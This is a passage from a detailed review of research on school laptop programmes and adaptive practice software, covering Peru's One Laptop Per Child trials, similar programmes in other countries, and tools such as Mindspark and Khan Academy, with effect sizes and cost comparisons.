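To allow for this, the team calculated q-values, which give the share of false alarms one would have to accept to count a result as real. For finishing primary or secondary school on time, the q-value is 0.134, meaning that about 13 percent of findings this strong would be false alarms. This is above the conventional cut-offs of 5 and 10 percent. In a 2025 column, also called *One Laptop Per Child*, the researchers note that the drop in grade progression is only just significant at the 10 percent level after correction.

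Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026) estimate that on-time primary completion fell by 2.1 percentage points, but they cannot rule out no effect. Their paper, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, summarises a 2025 journal article. It would be wrong to tell a ministry that laptops hold children back a year, or to treat the laptops as harmless because the results are statistically uncertain, since nearly all of these estimates point the same way. Distraction is one possible mechanism. In the 2013 survey, pupils from poorer homes in laptop schools were 23 percentage points more likely than their counterparts in control schools to have used computers at school for entertainment in the previous week. Among better-off pupils, the difference was 8 points.

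#### Teachers and skills after four years

The same survey covered 140 of the schools and tested both teachers and pupils. In laptop schools, teachers were 35 percentage points more likely to have been trained on the laptops than teachers in the other schools, where 28 percent had been. They did not score significantly better on tests of using the OLPC laptop, an ordinary computer or the internet. They reported using computers in class for about 0.8 hours more each week than the 3.7 hours reported in the other schools, but that difference could be due to chance.

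Pupils learned to operate the laptop, scoring 0.41 SD higher on a test of using it. They showed a much smaller and less certain gain in using ordinary computers, and almost none in using the internet. The laptop ran its own unusual software, which employers and secondary schools were unlikely to use.

In *Do Children Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run?*, Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues (2025) conclude that personal devices without guidance on teaching are costly and insufficient. They suggest adaptive software that follows the curriculum, which schools could run in a computer lab without buying a device for each child. The Peruvian lottery did not test this suggestion, since no school in it received such software.

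### Did the laptops improve reasoning?

The first trial had one encouraging result. Besides maths and language, Cristia and colleagues gave pupils three tests of general thinking, and pupils with laptops did better on all three. They scored 0.11 SD higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the child picks the piece that completes a visual pattern. They scored 0.13 SD higher on a verbal fluency test, writing as many words as possible beginning with P in three minutes, and 0.09 SD higher on a coding test, matching symbols to digits at speed. The average gain of 0.11 SD equals about five months of normal development, which is a lot for 15 months with a laptop, but it narrowly missed significance at the 5 percent level.

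In 40 percent of the schools, testers mistakenly gave at least some pupils extra time on the two timed tests, typically ten minutes instead of three. The average gain was larger, about 0.2 SD, in the schools that kept to the time limit. The team's explanation is that the extra minutes let the comparison pupils catch up.

The 2013 survey repeated the three tests. The gain on Raven's matrices fell to 0.05 SD and the coding gain to 0.03, and Cueto and colleagues report no significant effect on cognitive skills overall. But the survey covered fewer schools, and its combined estimate was 0.14 SD, slightly above the earlier one, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.32. This result doesn't confirm the early gain, but it is consistent with it.

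The evidence from Lima casts more doubt on cognitive gains. Using six cognitive tests and nearly 2,000 children, Malamud and colleagues could rule out an average gain above 0.09 SD from a laptop with internet, slightly less than the gain found in the rural trial. Lima children, however, were already familiar with computers. In the earlier home-laptop trial, Beuermann and colleagues found no significant gain on Raven's matrices overall, but a gain of 0.08 SD among children who had not had a computer at home before. A first computer may therefore improve some kinds of thinking a little, but few pupils in a district with one device each will be new to computers when an AI tutor arrives. In Peru, any such gain did not show up in later exam results.

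### Do schools just need more time?

Another hopeful reading is that schools take years to learn how to use new technology, so early trials stop too soon. The best evidence for this also comes from Peru. *Dynamic Impacts of School-based Internet Access on Student Learning* (Kho, Lakdawala and Nakasone, 2021) covers 23,318 public primary schools, more than 11,000 of which got an internet connection between 2007 and 2020, and uses exam scores for 2.3 million second-graders.

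Schools were not connected by lottery, so Kho and colleagues used an *event study*, a form of difference-in-differences that lines schools up by years since connection. It compares the change in second-graders' scores after a school was connected with the change over the same period in schools still waiting. They found no sign that scores were already rising before the internet arrived, and changes in textbooks, buildings or computers did not account for the result.

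In the first year, connected schools gained 0.028 SD in maths and 0.018 SD in reading. Five years after connection, the gains were 0.111 and 0.063. Each year's second-graders were new children, so the effect grew because the schools changed. They seem to have become better at using the internet. Lakdawala, Nakasone and Kho (2023) noted that short-run estimates alone would have led to different conclusions.

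They also point out that earlier evaluations of school technology covered between 13 and 318 schools and often estimated gains of 0.05 to 0.11 SD that were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Some of those programmes may therefore have produced small real gains. This is a fair criticism of Peru's 15-month trial, whose confidence interval reaches 0.11. It applies much less to the follow-up, where the estimates are below zero and the upper limits are low.

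If laptop schools had needed time, their results should have improved relative to the others as the years passed. Cueto and colleagues' estimates for each year's second-graders, in SD, show no such climb:

| Exam year | Maths | Reading | Extra OLPC laptops per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | −0.053 | −0.071 | 1.05 |
| 2010 | −0.105 | −0.123 | 1.11 |
| 2011 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.72 |
| 2012 | 0.043 | −0.004 | 0.91 |
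| 2013 | −0.079 | −0.050 | 0.87 |
| 2014 | −0.196 | −0.204 | 0.83 |
| 2015 | 0.079 | 0.029 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | −0.093 | −0.050 | 0.77 |

The standard errors are around 0.1, so the yearly estimates fluctuate and no single one means much. Only 2014 comes close to significance, and Cueto and colleagues treat it as an outlier. Still, a school effect that grew to 0.11 SD in maths by the fifth year should have raised the estimates in the later rows, and the last of them is negative.

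Cueto and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the two studies disagree: the internet may add something that a laptop lacks, the studies took place in different settings, and they used different methods. The settings differ a good deal. The national programme that provided many of the internet connections asked schools to have electricity and a secure computer lab, and gave priority to larger schools. The laptop study took small rural schools with mixed-grade classes, and only about one in five of those had internet even in 2019.

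Staffing may matter more than any of this. Kho and colleagues found that connected schools gradually hired teachers with formal computer training. By the fifth year, these schools were 30 percent more likely to have such a teacher than before the connection, and test scores rose at about the same pace as the hiring. The gain of 0.111 SD may therefore be due as much to the new teachers as to the connection. After four years and a training course, teachers in the laptop schools were not measurably better with computers than teachers elsewhere.

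## Laptop results in other countries

Several governments have run laptop programmes with better-connected schools and more support for teachers than Peru had, with mixed results. Peru's laptops went to small, poor village schools that mostly had no internet, and the teachers there got little guidance on using them, so it was reasonable to hope for better results elsewhere.

### Uruguay: the same laptops with an internet connection

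Uruguay bought the same kind of laptop from OLPC and removed many of the practical obstacles. Under Plan Ceibal, which began in late 2007, the government connected public schools to wireless internet and gave every primary pupil a laptop to take home, province by province. Montevideo, the capital, and neighbouring Canelones came last, in 2009. According to *Technology and Educational Choices* (Yanguas, 2018), the share of children aged 6 to 15 with a computer at home rose from 50 to 90 percent within two quarters of the programme's arrival. By 2017 the programme had cost about $600 per pupil.

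For *El impacto en el aprendizaje del programa Una Laptop por Niño*, de Melo, Machado and Miranda (2017) followed about 2,080 pupils in 90 schools. The pupils took a UNESCO test for Latin American countries in October 2006, in third grade, and Uruguay's national test in October 2009, when most were in sixth. By the second test every pupil had a laptop, but some had owned one for nearly two years and others for a few days, so the team could check whether pupils who had owned a laptop for longer had made more progress.

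In an initial analysis of Uruguay's programme, each year with a laptop was associated with a gain of 0.16 SD in maths (standard error 0.05). But pupils outside Montevideo had owned their laptops longest, so anything else that helped the provinces catch up with the capital would also look like an effect of the laptops. Official records showed that the mix of new and experienced teachers was already changing differently in Montevideo before laptops arrived there. When de Melo and colleagues allowed for a separate trend in the capital, the maths gain fell to 0.04 SD (standard error 0.096). The reading estimate was −0.07 SD (standard error 0.11).

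The study takes away the evidence for a gain but doesn't show that there was none. The interval for maths runs from −0.15 to 0.23, which still includes the 0.16 gain that the correction removed.

The team's explanation is that teachers didn't use the laptops for anything that would raise maths or reading scores. When asked what they mostly did with the laptops in class, 68 percent of pupils said they searched the internet for information. Teacher training was optional, and daily use in lessons was far from universal. In addition, 83 percent of head teachers said that fewer than half of their pupils could be online at once. Head teachers were still extremely positive about the programme, especially its effect on pupils' motivation, so a district that relied on their opinions would have judged it a success.

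Yanguas looked for longer-term effects. Pupils who had already left middle school when the programme reached their province got no laptop, while slightly younger ones did. She checked whether the younger groups' schooling, measured at about age 19, departed from the trend among older groups in the same province. The estimated gain was 0.07 years of schooling, or roughly three weeks, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.35 years. The interval excludes an extra half-year of schooling but not an extra three or four months. The older groups had also caught up in home computer access by age 18, so she was comparing earlier access with later access.

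Yanguas offers a plausible explanation for the lack of effect, based on what young people said about school and the internet. Lack of interest was the main reason they gave for dropping out, cited by 55 percent, and only about a tenth of internet use was for learning. In the published version, *Technology and educational choices*, Yanguas (2020) adds that the gap in schooling between private and public school pupils persisted although the gap in technology had closed.

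Her results on university subjects are less stable. In the 2018 version, students who had received laptops were more likely to choose health-related degrees, and the estimate for science and technology was positive but could have been due to chance. In the 2020 version, they were less likely to choose science and technology. Neither version is good evidence that laptops lead pupils towards or away from technical careers.

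The pooled results from Latin America are slightly worse. *What works to improve early grade literacy in Latin America*, a systematic review, combined the Uruguayan study with randomized trials from Peru and found an effect on reading of −0.06 SD, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.00. The reviewers urged caution because laptops were not randomly assigned in Uruguay.

### Honduras: laptops in place of textbooks

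The Honduran government tried to cover part of the cost of its laptops by saving on printed textbooks. In 2013 a lottery divided 271 primary schools in poor communities into two groups. One group got new printed maths and Spanish textbooks, and the other got OLPC laptops with the textbooks stored on them, along with an internet connection, some interactive exercises and 23 reading books. The laptops stayed at school for security reasons. In *Books or Laptops?*, Bando, Gallego and colleagues (2016) tested third- and fifth-graders in March and again in October, when pupils had had the laptops for about seven months.

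In the laptop schools, 99 percent of pupils said they used technology in maths or Spanish lessons, compared with 34 percent in the textbook schools. Both groups gained about 0.46 standard deviations in learning over the year, and Bando and colleagues concluded that laptops and textbooks did equally well.

That conclusion is slightly too favourable to the laptops. By chance, the lottery placed more rural schools in the laptop group (84 percent against 74), which biases an unadjusted comparison against the laptops. After adjusting for this and for other differences between schools, teachers and pupils, the combined maths and Spanish score was 0.08 SD lower with laptops in both grades (standard error 0.04), with a confidence interval from −0.16 to just below zero. If the true effect was −0.08 SD, pupils with laptops made about a sixth less progress that year than they would have made without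 them.

None of the differences stayed significant after the team corrected for testing many outcomes. But the correction makes a real loss harder to detect, and all the maths and Spanish estimates in both grades were negative.

Whether the swap was worth it depends on this point and on the costs. Bando and colleagues assumed that a $303 laptop lasts four years, which makes $76 a year. Support, internet and training for head teachers bring that to $95 per pupil. Two textbooks at $14 each save $28. They then credited the laptops with $35 for computer skills, assuming that these would raise a pupil's later wages by 1 percent. The annual shortfall is

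$$95 - 28 - 35 = 32 \text{ dollars},$$

which three more digital textbooks would cover. Without the assumed wage gain, the shortfall is $67 and it would take five more. The researchers measured computer skills only in the laptop schools, so nobody knows how much of the $35 the programme earned. The calculation also treats the loss in test scores as zero.

Bando and colleagues consider the result consistent with a programme that changed the medium but not the teaching. Pupils read the same books on a screen, the exercises did not adapt to them, and the teachers' role stayed the same.

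### Colombia and Beijing: what the computers were for

Colombia's Computers for Education programme placed computers donated by companies in public schools, where teachers were supposed to use them in language lessons. It was not one-to-one, but it is relevant to laptop programmes because it included the teacher training that critics of OLPC found missing in Peru. *The use and misuse of computers in education* (Barrera-Osorio and Linden, 2009) reports a two-year randomized evaluation in 97 schools with 5,201 children, which found little effect on test scores in any grade or subject, for boys or for girls. J-PAL's *The Use and Misuse of Computers in Education* also reports that the programme did not change how long pupils studied or how they felt about school.

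The Colombian programme trained teachers and increased the number of computers, but Barrera-Osorio and Linden concluded that it fell short because schools failed to build the computers into their teaching. Training alone is therefore not enough, at least in the form these teachers received.

The Beijing programme centred on software. In *Can One-to-One Computing Narrow the Digital Divide and the Educational Gap*, Mo, Swinnen and colleagues (2013) studied 300 third-graders in 13 schools for the children of migrant workers. Half received a laptop loaded with computer-assisted learning software and a one-hour session on how to use it. After six months the laptop group was 0.17 SD ahead in maths and 0.33 SD ahead in computer skills. Among children who had never used a computer before, the gain in computer skills was 0.78 SD. The researchers' *One Laptop Per Child* project page reports that the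 laptop group was also more likely to use a computer for learning and less likely to watch television.

The maths result is shakier than it sounds. De Melo and colleagues point out that it was significant only at the 10 percent level, and that reading did not improve. An estimate of 0.17 that passes the 10 percent test but not the 5 percent test must have a standard error of between

$$\frac{0.17}{1.96} \approx 0.087 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.17}{1.645} \approx 0.103,$$

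so its 95 percent interval runs from about zero, or slightly below, to about 0.35. That is compatible with a large gain and with almost none. Because every child in the laptop group got both the machine and the software, the trial also can't show which of them helped.

### Catalonia and Sweden: richer school systems

Schools in Peru, Honduras and Colombia had few resources, whereas Catalonia is a wealthy region of Spain. In 2009 it began a programme called eduCAT for pupils entering secondary school. Families paid half the price of each laptop, with help for those who could not afford it. Schools got wireless internet, digital boards, and e-books to replace printed textbooks. From the second year, schools could have two pupils share a laptop, though most kept one per pupil. The government dropped the programme in 2012–13 for financial reasons.

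Mora Corral, Escardíbul Ferrà and Di Pietro (2018), in *Computers and students' achievement*, reported that eduCAT lowered scores in Catalan, Spanish, English and maths by 0.20 to 0.22 SD, with a larger loss among boys in most subjects. This is the worst result for any large laptop programme. The study used the records of 175,493 pupils, which makes its estimates very precise but doesn't make the comparison fair. Schools volunteered for eduCAT, and the government took those that signed up first. The participating schools were more often public, larger and more disadvantaged than the schools that stayed out, and their pupils had done slightly worse at the end of primary school.

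In the 2017 conference version, Mora, Escardíbul and Di Pietro show how the estimate for Catalan moves as they change the method:

| Method | Effect on Catalan score (SD) |
|---|---|
| Plain comparison of participating and other schools | −0.118 |
| Adjusting for pupil and school characteristics | −0.026 |
| Also removing all fixed differences between schools | −0.028 |
| Matching each pupil with similar pupils elsewhere | −0.030 to −0.056 |
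| Matching, and removing fixed differences between schools | −0.100 |
| Matching, using each pupil's progress since primary school | −0.029 to −0.032 |
| The same, and removing fixed differences between schools | −0.22 |

The headline figure, in the last row, is seven times as large as the one above it. The researchers call matching their best approach because they consider its results consistent with their other estimates, but most of the other estimates in the table are much smaller. Removing fixed differences also hardly changed the ordinary regression, so it is unclear why it should matter so much after matching. The researchers also had to abandon difference-in-differences, because scores in the two groups of schools had not been moving in parallel. They then surveyed the region's schools about training, equipment, absenteeism and changes to the curriculum, and 693 responded. Adding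 these answers to the analysis did not alter the result, though the researchers acknowledge that some hidden difference may remain. The safest reading is that eduCAT did not help and may have done some harm, probably less than 0.2 SD.

Mora and colleagues did not identify a cause. They say a government should check schools' networks, teacher training and the availability of online material before starting a programme, and they cite research in which Catalan teachers seemed reluctant to use technology in class.

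Swedish municipalities decided for themselves whether and when to give pupils devices, so some schools had them years before others. Hall, Lundin and Sibbmark (2021), in *A laptop for every child?*, used these differences to study pupils at the end of lower secondary school. They found no important average effect on test scores, on whether pupils went on to upper secondary school, or on which track they chose there.

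The average effects may mask a difference by family background. The researchers found some evidence that devices lowered maths scores among pupils whose parents had less education and made these pupils less likely to enter a college-preparatory programme. As with sixth-grade maths in Peru, a result for one subgroup deserves caution. In Uruguay, neither de Melo and colleagues nor Yanguas found that effects differed reliably with parents' education. Even the possibility of such a difference would worry a school system that bought laptops to narrow the gap between rich and poor.

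### The evidence for gains

In India, by contrast, *Access to technology and foundational math proficiency among students* found better basic maths among pupils whom a free-laptop programme could have reached than among those it could not, especially in poor households. The pupils within reach also spent more time learning at school and on their own, spent less time with private tutors, and understood more English words. Girls gained less, and the researchers suspect that some poor families sold their daughters' laptops. The study is quasi-experimental and assumes parallel trends, an assumption that failed in Uruguay and Catalonia.

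The best-known American success is Mooresville, a small school district in North Carolina. From 2008 it gave a laptop to every pupil from fourth grade up, replaced much of its printed material with a digital curriculum and gave its teachers extensive training. *One-to-One Technology and Student Outcomes* (Hull and Duch, 2019) compared its pupils with those in neighbouring districts, before and after the programme began. Early effects were indistinguishable from zero. After several years, maths scores were about 0.13 standard deviations higher than the comparison predicted, while the evidence on reading was weaker.

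Mooresville moved textbooks onto laptops, as Honduras and Catalonia did, and trained teachers, as Colombia did. It did both in one district under one leadership, and kept going for years. This combination makes it a good model to copy, but the effect of the laptops is hard to isolate. With only one district to study, anything else that changed after 2008, from staffing to the use of test data, would be counted as an effect of the laptops. Studying thousands of Mooresville's pupils does not solve this problem, because all of them experienced the same changes.

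The Texas Technology Immersion Pilot tried a similar package in more places, giving middle schools laptops for every pupil and teacher, curriculum software, online tests, training and technical support. The Texas Center for Educational Research compared 21 of these schools with 21 similar ones. Pupils became better with technology, but the effects on state test scores were small, and clearer in maths than in reading. Schools also differed widely in how much of the package they put into practice. With only 21 schools in each group, an effect of 0.05 or 0.10 SD is hard to detect, so the study does not rule out a real gain.

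*Learning in One-to-One Laptop Environments* (Zheng, Warschauer and colleagues, 2016) is the strongest challenge to the pessimistic view. This meta-analysis, a study that averages the results of others, found average gains of roughly 0.15 to 0.25 SD in English, writing, maths and science. Mark Warschauer is not an uncritical supporter of laptops, having published a critique of OLPC with Morgan Ames in 2010. The meta-analysis reviewed 96 articles and dissertations, mostly about American schools, where programmes usually came with teacher training and a curriculum. If Peru's problem was the lack of these things, we would expect gains in American schools.

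But the meta-analysis averaged only 10 of the 96 studies it reviewed, and not all of them covered every subject. Few early laptop programmes chose their schools by lottery, so the averages depend heavily on comparisons with pupils or schools that seemed similar. Averaging reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that most of the studies share. If keen schools adopt laptops first and would have improved anyway, the averages will include gains that the laptops did not cause. The gain of 0.16 SD that disappeared in Uruguay is about as large as the average maths gain in the meta-analysis, so a mistake of this size is possible. The review also covers only studies published by May 2015, so it misses the results from Honduras, Catalonia, Sweden and Mooresville, as well as Peru's long follow-up.

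### What separates gains from nulls and losses

The table sets the programmes side by side, with 95 percent intervals in brackets where the published figures allow them.

| Programme | Comparison | Sample | Effect on test scores (SD) | What came with the devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, long follow-up | Lottery | 531 rural schools | Maths −0.04 (−0.13 to 0.04); reading −0.06 (−0.14 to 0.03) | General software, little guidance |
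| Honduras | Lottery | 271 schools | Maths and Spanish combined −0.08 (−0.16 to 0.00), against new textbooks | Digital textbooks, internet |
| Colombia | Lottery | 97 schools | Little or none | Shared computers, teacher training |
| Beijing | Lottery | 300 pupils in 13 schools | Maths 0.17 (about 0 to 0.35); no gain in reading | Practice software, one-hour session |
| Uruguay | Longer against shorter ownership | 2,080 pupils in 90 schools | Per year: maths 0.04 (−0.15 to 0.23); reading −0.07 (−0.28 to 0.15) | Internet, optional teacher training |
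| Catalonia | Volunteer schools against others | 175,493 pupils | −0.03 to −0.22, depending on method | E-books, digital boards |
| Sweden | Early against late or no adoption | Lower secondary pupils | No important average effect | Varied by municipality |
| India | Pupils in reach of the programme against others | Not a lottery | Gain in basic maths, largest in poor households | Free laptops |
| Mooresville | One district against its neighbours | One district | Maths about 0.13 after several years | Digital curriculum, heavy teacher training |
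| Texas | Similar schools | 42 middle schools | Small, clearer in maths | Software, training, technical support |

Peru's results are fairly typical. Laptop programmes in countries with better internet, richer families and more teacher support still usually had an average effect close to zero, and most reading estimates were slightly negative. De Melo and colleagues cite an unpublished study of OLPC in Nepal that found lower reading scores and no change in maths.

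The programmes that raised scores did so in maths. In Beijing, Mooresville and Texas, the programme gave pupils specific maths work to do on the laptop. Where scores stayed flat, researchers usually found that lessons had not changed. Pupils searched the internet in Uruguay and read the same textbooks on a screen in Honduras. India doesn't fit this pattern, because its pupils apparently gained by studying more, whatever was on the laptop. Neither training nor digital content alone explains the results, since Colombia's programme included training and Catalonia's included digital content, but scores rose in neither.

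The evidence is stronger for the first half of this explanation than for the second. Large lotteries in Peru and Honduras, along with several national or regional programmes, support the claim that handing out laptops does not by itself raise scores. The claim that a curriculum and training make a laptop programme succeed rests on 300 children in Beijing, one district in North Carolina and 42 schools in Texas. The larger gains also come from the smaller or less reliable studies, as one would expect if some of those gains were due to chance or to keener schools.

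The researchers' explanations for failure are also weak because most of them came after the results. A team that finds no effect will look for reasons, and will nearly always find teachers who did not use the computers as intended. Schools in successful programmes probably had such teachers too. To test the explanations, a government would have to give laptops to all the schools in a study and randomly choose which of them also got the software or the training. None of these programmes did that.

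## Whether teaching software succeeds where laptops alone did not

Researchers tested teaching software for decades before language models arrived, and their results help to show whether laptops failed because they lacked such software. According to Oreopoulos and Low, field experiments with maths practice programs generally find gains of 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations (SD). These gains are larger than those from most laptop programmes but smaller than the average of roughly 0.3 SD from human tutoring. Some trials fall far outside this range, from a loss of more than 0.5 SD to a gain of nearly 0.5 SD, and the quality of the software explains only part of the variation.

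### How practice software adapts to a pupil

Mindspark, a program that the Indian firm Educational Initiatives developed over more than ten years, starts with a diagnostic test. The questions get harder or easier until the pupil gets some right and some wrong, and teaching begins at that level. After each activity, the software updates its estimate of the pupil's level and picks the next activity, drawing on a bank of more than 45,000 questions. A ninth-grader who does arithmetic at a fifth-grade level therefore gets fifth-grade work, whatever the rest of the class is doing.

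The firm also uses records of past answers to sort mistakes by type. A pupil who thinks that 1/3 + 1/4 is 2/7 needs different help from one who answers 2/12, having found the common denominator but not converted the numerators. Such software can show each pupil a different prewritten explanation.

Khan Academy's practice platform works similarly. Pupils move on once they have shown that they can do a skill, which educators call *mastery learning*. Emma Brunskill, a computer scientist who has studied the platform, suggests in Stanford's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026) that mastery learning may be why such programs are rare in classrooms. A teacher finds it harder to manage one pupil working at grade three and another at grade two than a whole class doing the same worksheet.

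### Gujarat: the same software with opposite results

Linden (2008), in *Complement or Substitute*, tested a simpler program in schools that the non-profit Gyan Shala ran for poor families in the Indian state of Gujarat. The program gave second- and third-graders maths exercises that roughly followed the day's lesson and did not adapt to the pupil. Two children shared each old, donated computer, one using the mouse and the other the keyboard, and each worked on half of the screen.

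In the first year, 11 of 23 schools received the program by lottery. Children in those schools left their lessons to practise for about a third of the three-hour school day, and they finished 0.57 SD behind the comparison schools in maths. In the second year, 19 of 37 schools in other districts received it through a new lottery. Children there practised before or after class and finished 0.28 SD ahead of the comparison schools.

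The gain is less certain than the loss. With Linden's standard errors of about 0.17 and 0.25, the interval for the gain runs from −0.07 to 0.63 and the one for the loss from −1.09 to −0.04. (A second statistical model, which makes stronger assumptions about how pupils in a school resemble each other, puts the gain at 0.33 and makes it significant.) The contrast between the two years is firmer than either result alone:

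$$\frac{0.28 - (-0.57)}{\sqrt{0.17^2 + 0.25^2}} \approx \frac{0.85}{0.30} \approx 2.8$$

A gap of 2.8 standard errors is unlikely to be chance. Olsen and Thomas attribute it to one design choice, whether the software replaced teaching time or supplemented it. They are probably right, but that choice was not randomised. Gyan Shala had planned to run the programme outside school hours in both years, but local administrators in the first two districts put it into lessons instead. Those districts were also more rural, their pupils had the software for only half a year, and about a third of the pupils missed the final test.

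The replacement explanation is convincing because the computers displaced good teaching. Gyan Shala gave its teachers a script in 15-minute blocks, and in an earlier test its third-graders had outscored fourth-graders from public schools in a nearby city. A school with weaker lessons would lose less by giving some of them up. Linden suggests this could explain why software that replaces teaching time has helped pupils more in India than in rich countries, where the lessons are better. In the United States, for example, a 2007 evaluation of several reading and maths programs found no effect on scores.

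### Delhi: software at the right level

Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019), in *Disrupting Education*, tested the Mindspark software in three after-school centres in poor neighbourhoods of Delhi. A lottery gave free places to about half of 619 pupils, nearly all in grades 6 to 9. Six days a week, the centres offered 45 minutes on the software and 45 minutes of supervised study in a group of about 15.

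After four and a half months the winners were 0.37 SD ahead in maths and 0.23 SD ahead in Hindi. These are intent-to-treat effects, and the winners attended only 58 percent of the sessions on average. Attending for 90 days would have produced estimated gains of 0.60 SD in maths and 0.39 SD in Hindi.

Mindspark's diagnostic test shows why ordinary lessons achieved so little. The average sixth-grader was two and a half grades behind in maths, the average ninth-grader was four and a half grades behind, and pupils in the same grade spanned five or six grade levels. The weakest third of the comparison group made no measurable progress during the study.

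In maths, the students who won access to Mindspark improved only on questions below their grade level, which is what the software had been giving them. On the schools' end-of-year exams they scored 0.19 SD higher in Hindi but no higher in maths, so an education ministry that judged Mindspark by those exams would have concluded that it had failed in maths.

#### Was it the software?

The lottery winners got software, group study and up to nine extra hours a week, so the results cannot show which of these helped. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that the software produced most of the gains, and their best evidence is another experiment, by Berry and Mukherjee, in the same city at the same time. Pratham, a respected education non-profit, offered pupils in grades 6 to 8 two hours of after-school tutoring six days a week, in groups of up to 20 and without computers. After a full year these pupils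 scored no higher in maths or language, so extra hours and small groups were evidently not enough.

But Pratham's tutors, unlike Mindspark, kept to the grade-level curriculum, which was far beyond most of these pupils. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of software from the benefit of easier material. People can also teach at the right level. In two other Indian cities, local volunteers with no teaching qualifications raised primary pupils' scores by starting from what each child already knew. Software's advantage is that it can do this for a whole class spread over six grade levels.

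Two details of the Delhi centres suggest that the software helped. Children from grades 1 to 9 sometimes sat in the same group session, which would have made little sense if the group teaching mattered much, and the maths gains matched what the program taught. The instructors were still important, because they got pupils to come and kept them working. The researchers therefore present their result as a measure of how much technology can add to what an instructor achieves, not as the effect of software alone.

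### Khan Academy in ordinary classrooms

Pupils in Delhi had applied for a place and had an adult watching them. Most American pupils meet practice software when a teacher decides to use it for a few minutes a week. Eames and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-assisted learning in the real world*, used three years of records on more than 200,000 pupils in districts that had bought a version of Khan Academy linked to their maths tests. A class that practised for 6.6 hours in a year, or about 11 minutes a week, gained 0.031 SD compared with no practice. The return per hour was

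$$\frac{0.031}{6.6} \approx 0.0047 \text{ SD}.$$

Practice time was not assigned at random, and keen pupils practise more, so comparing heavy users with light users would exaggerate the effect. Yamkovenko, a member of the research team, explains in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* that the team used the average practice time of each pupil's classmates, which depends mostly on the teacher, rather than the pupil's own. It then compared each pupil and each teacher with themselves in other years. If a teacher's classes averaged four hours of practice one year and 12 the next, a return of 0.0047 SD an hour would mean the second class should do about 0.04 SD better than the pupils' own records and the teacher's usual results would predict.

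This method fails if something else improved in the same year. The team checked reading scores, which would also have risen if the teacher had become better overall, and found no link with maths practice. That check would miss a change confined to maths, such as a new textbook or a maths coach who arrived with the software. The study is large enough that the small average gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but better maths teaching could still explain it. Two of the researchers work for Khan Academy, and Brunskill sits on its research advisory board.

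The 0.03 SD gain that discouraged Justin Reich came from 11 minutes of practice a week, and gains rose roughly in proportion to practice. At the 30 minutes a week that Khan Academy recommends, the projected gain is 0.085 SD, close to the average that Oreopoulos and Low found when Khanmigo was added in Tennessee. The projection holds only up to about 30 hours of practice a year, the most that the researchers observed. Reaching Mindspark's 0.37 SD at the same rate would take about 79 hours a year, or more than two hours a week.

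### What supervision adds

In Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, a trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues kept the software the same and varied only the support schools had for using it. All 83 residential government middle schools had Khan Academy. In schools chosen by lottery, the team also placed a full-time supervisor who kept the internet working, set up accounts, protected the weekly practice time and agreed the content with teachers. Use rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week. Over 31 weeks, maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation among both strong and weak pupils.

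Setting the gains against the hours of practice shows how much they depend on the setting:

| Setting | Maths practice on the software | Maths gain (SD) | Gain per hour (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American classrooms, Khan Academy | 6.6 hours | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Uttar Pradesh, Khan Academy with a supervisor | About 21 extra hours | About 0.45 | About 0.02 |
| Delhi, Mindspark with an instructor | About 12 to 19 hours | 0.37 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

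The hours for Delhi are approximate because pupils attended about 50 days on average and studied maths on between two and three of the six days each week. Some of the gain there may also come from the group study, which the table leaves out.

An hour of practice raised scores at least four times as much in the Indian programmes as in American classrooms, even with the same software. Longer practice time alone cannot explain the difference. A supervisor may have made practice more productive by keeping pupils on exercises they could learn from. Indian pupils, at least in Delhi, were also learning less from their ordinary lessons, so the software could add more. American teachers probably took some of the practice time from other maths work, in which case the 0.0047 SD is the gain from an hour of Khan Academy over that other work.

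Training the existing teachers is a cheaper alternative to hiring a supervisor. Oreopoulos, Gibbs and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively*, gave American maths teachers weekly coaching on Khan Academy and found gains of 0.12 to 0.22 SD. Classes that averaged at least 35 minutes of practice a week got most of the benefit. The Overdeck Family Foundation reports null or negative results in grades 7 and 8, where most pupils practised too little. However, 35 minutes may not be a true threshold, because the teachers who reached it believed in the program from the start and followed up with struggling pupils, so their classes might have done well with less practice.

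### Cost per gain

Whether software is worth buying also depends on how many devices it needs. In a Kenyan trial, Piper, Simmons Zuilkowski and colleagues (2016) compared three additions to an early reading programme: e-readers for pupils, tablets for teachers, and tablets for the supervisors who visit schools. Pupils in all three groups read better than pupils outside the programme, but no group read significantly better than the others or than pupils who had the programme without technology.

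When the gains are equal, the cheapest option is the most cost-effective. A class of 40 needs 40 e-readers but only one tablet for its teacher, and a supervisor's tablet can serve many classes. Piper and colleagues concluded that cost should matter most when governments choose between them. The e-readers mainly changed how children received their books, as the laptops did in Honduras, so the trial provides little evidence about adaptive practice.

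Practice software can be good value. Linden estimates that the after-school version in Gujarat cost $3.22 to $4.59 per pupil for each 0.1 SD gain, if the donated computers were worth $100 to $200 each. That is close to his figure for textbooks in Kenya ($4.01) but several times his figure for a remedial teaching programme in India ($1). The Delhi centres cost about $15 per pupil a month, or about $68 over four and a half months. That is $18 for each 0.1 SD in maths, and pupils also gained in Hindi. The firm estimated that the cost would fall to $4 a month, including hardware, in 50 government schools. If the gains were as large there, each 0.1 SD in maths would cost about $5.

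Too few parents paid the fee of about $3 a month, and all three Delhi centres closed soon after the experiment. Muralidharan and colleagues call their study an efficacy trial, meaning that it shows what the program can do when its developers run it carefully in a few places.

### How the software evidence bears on the three views

The evidence better supports Khan's claim that laptops lacked teaching than the claim that they lacked a tutor who can talk. Teaching software raised scores where laptops alone had not, but the largest gains came from prewritten exercises and hints. An AI tutor should therefore be judged by what its conversation adds to those exercises and hints. In Tennessee, students using Khanmigo gained about as much as would be expected from Khan Academy practice without AI.

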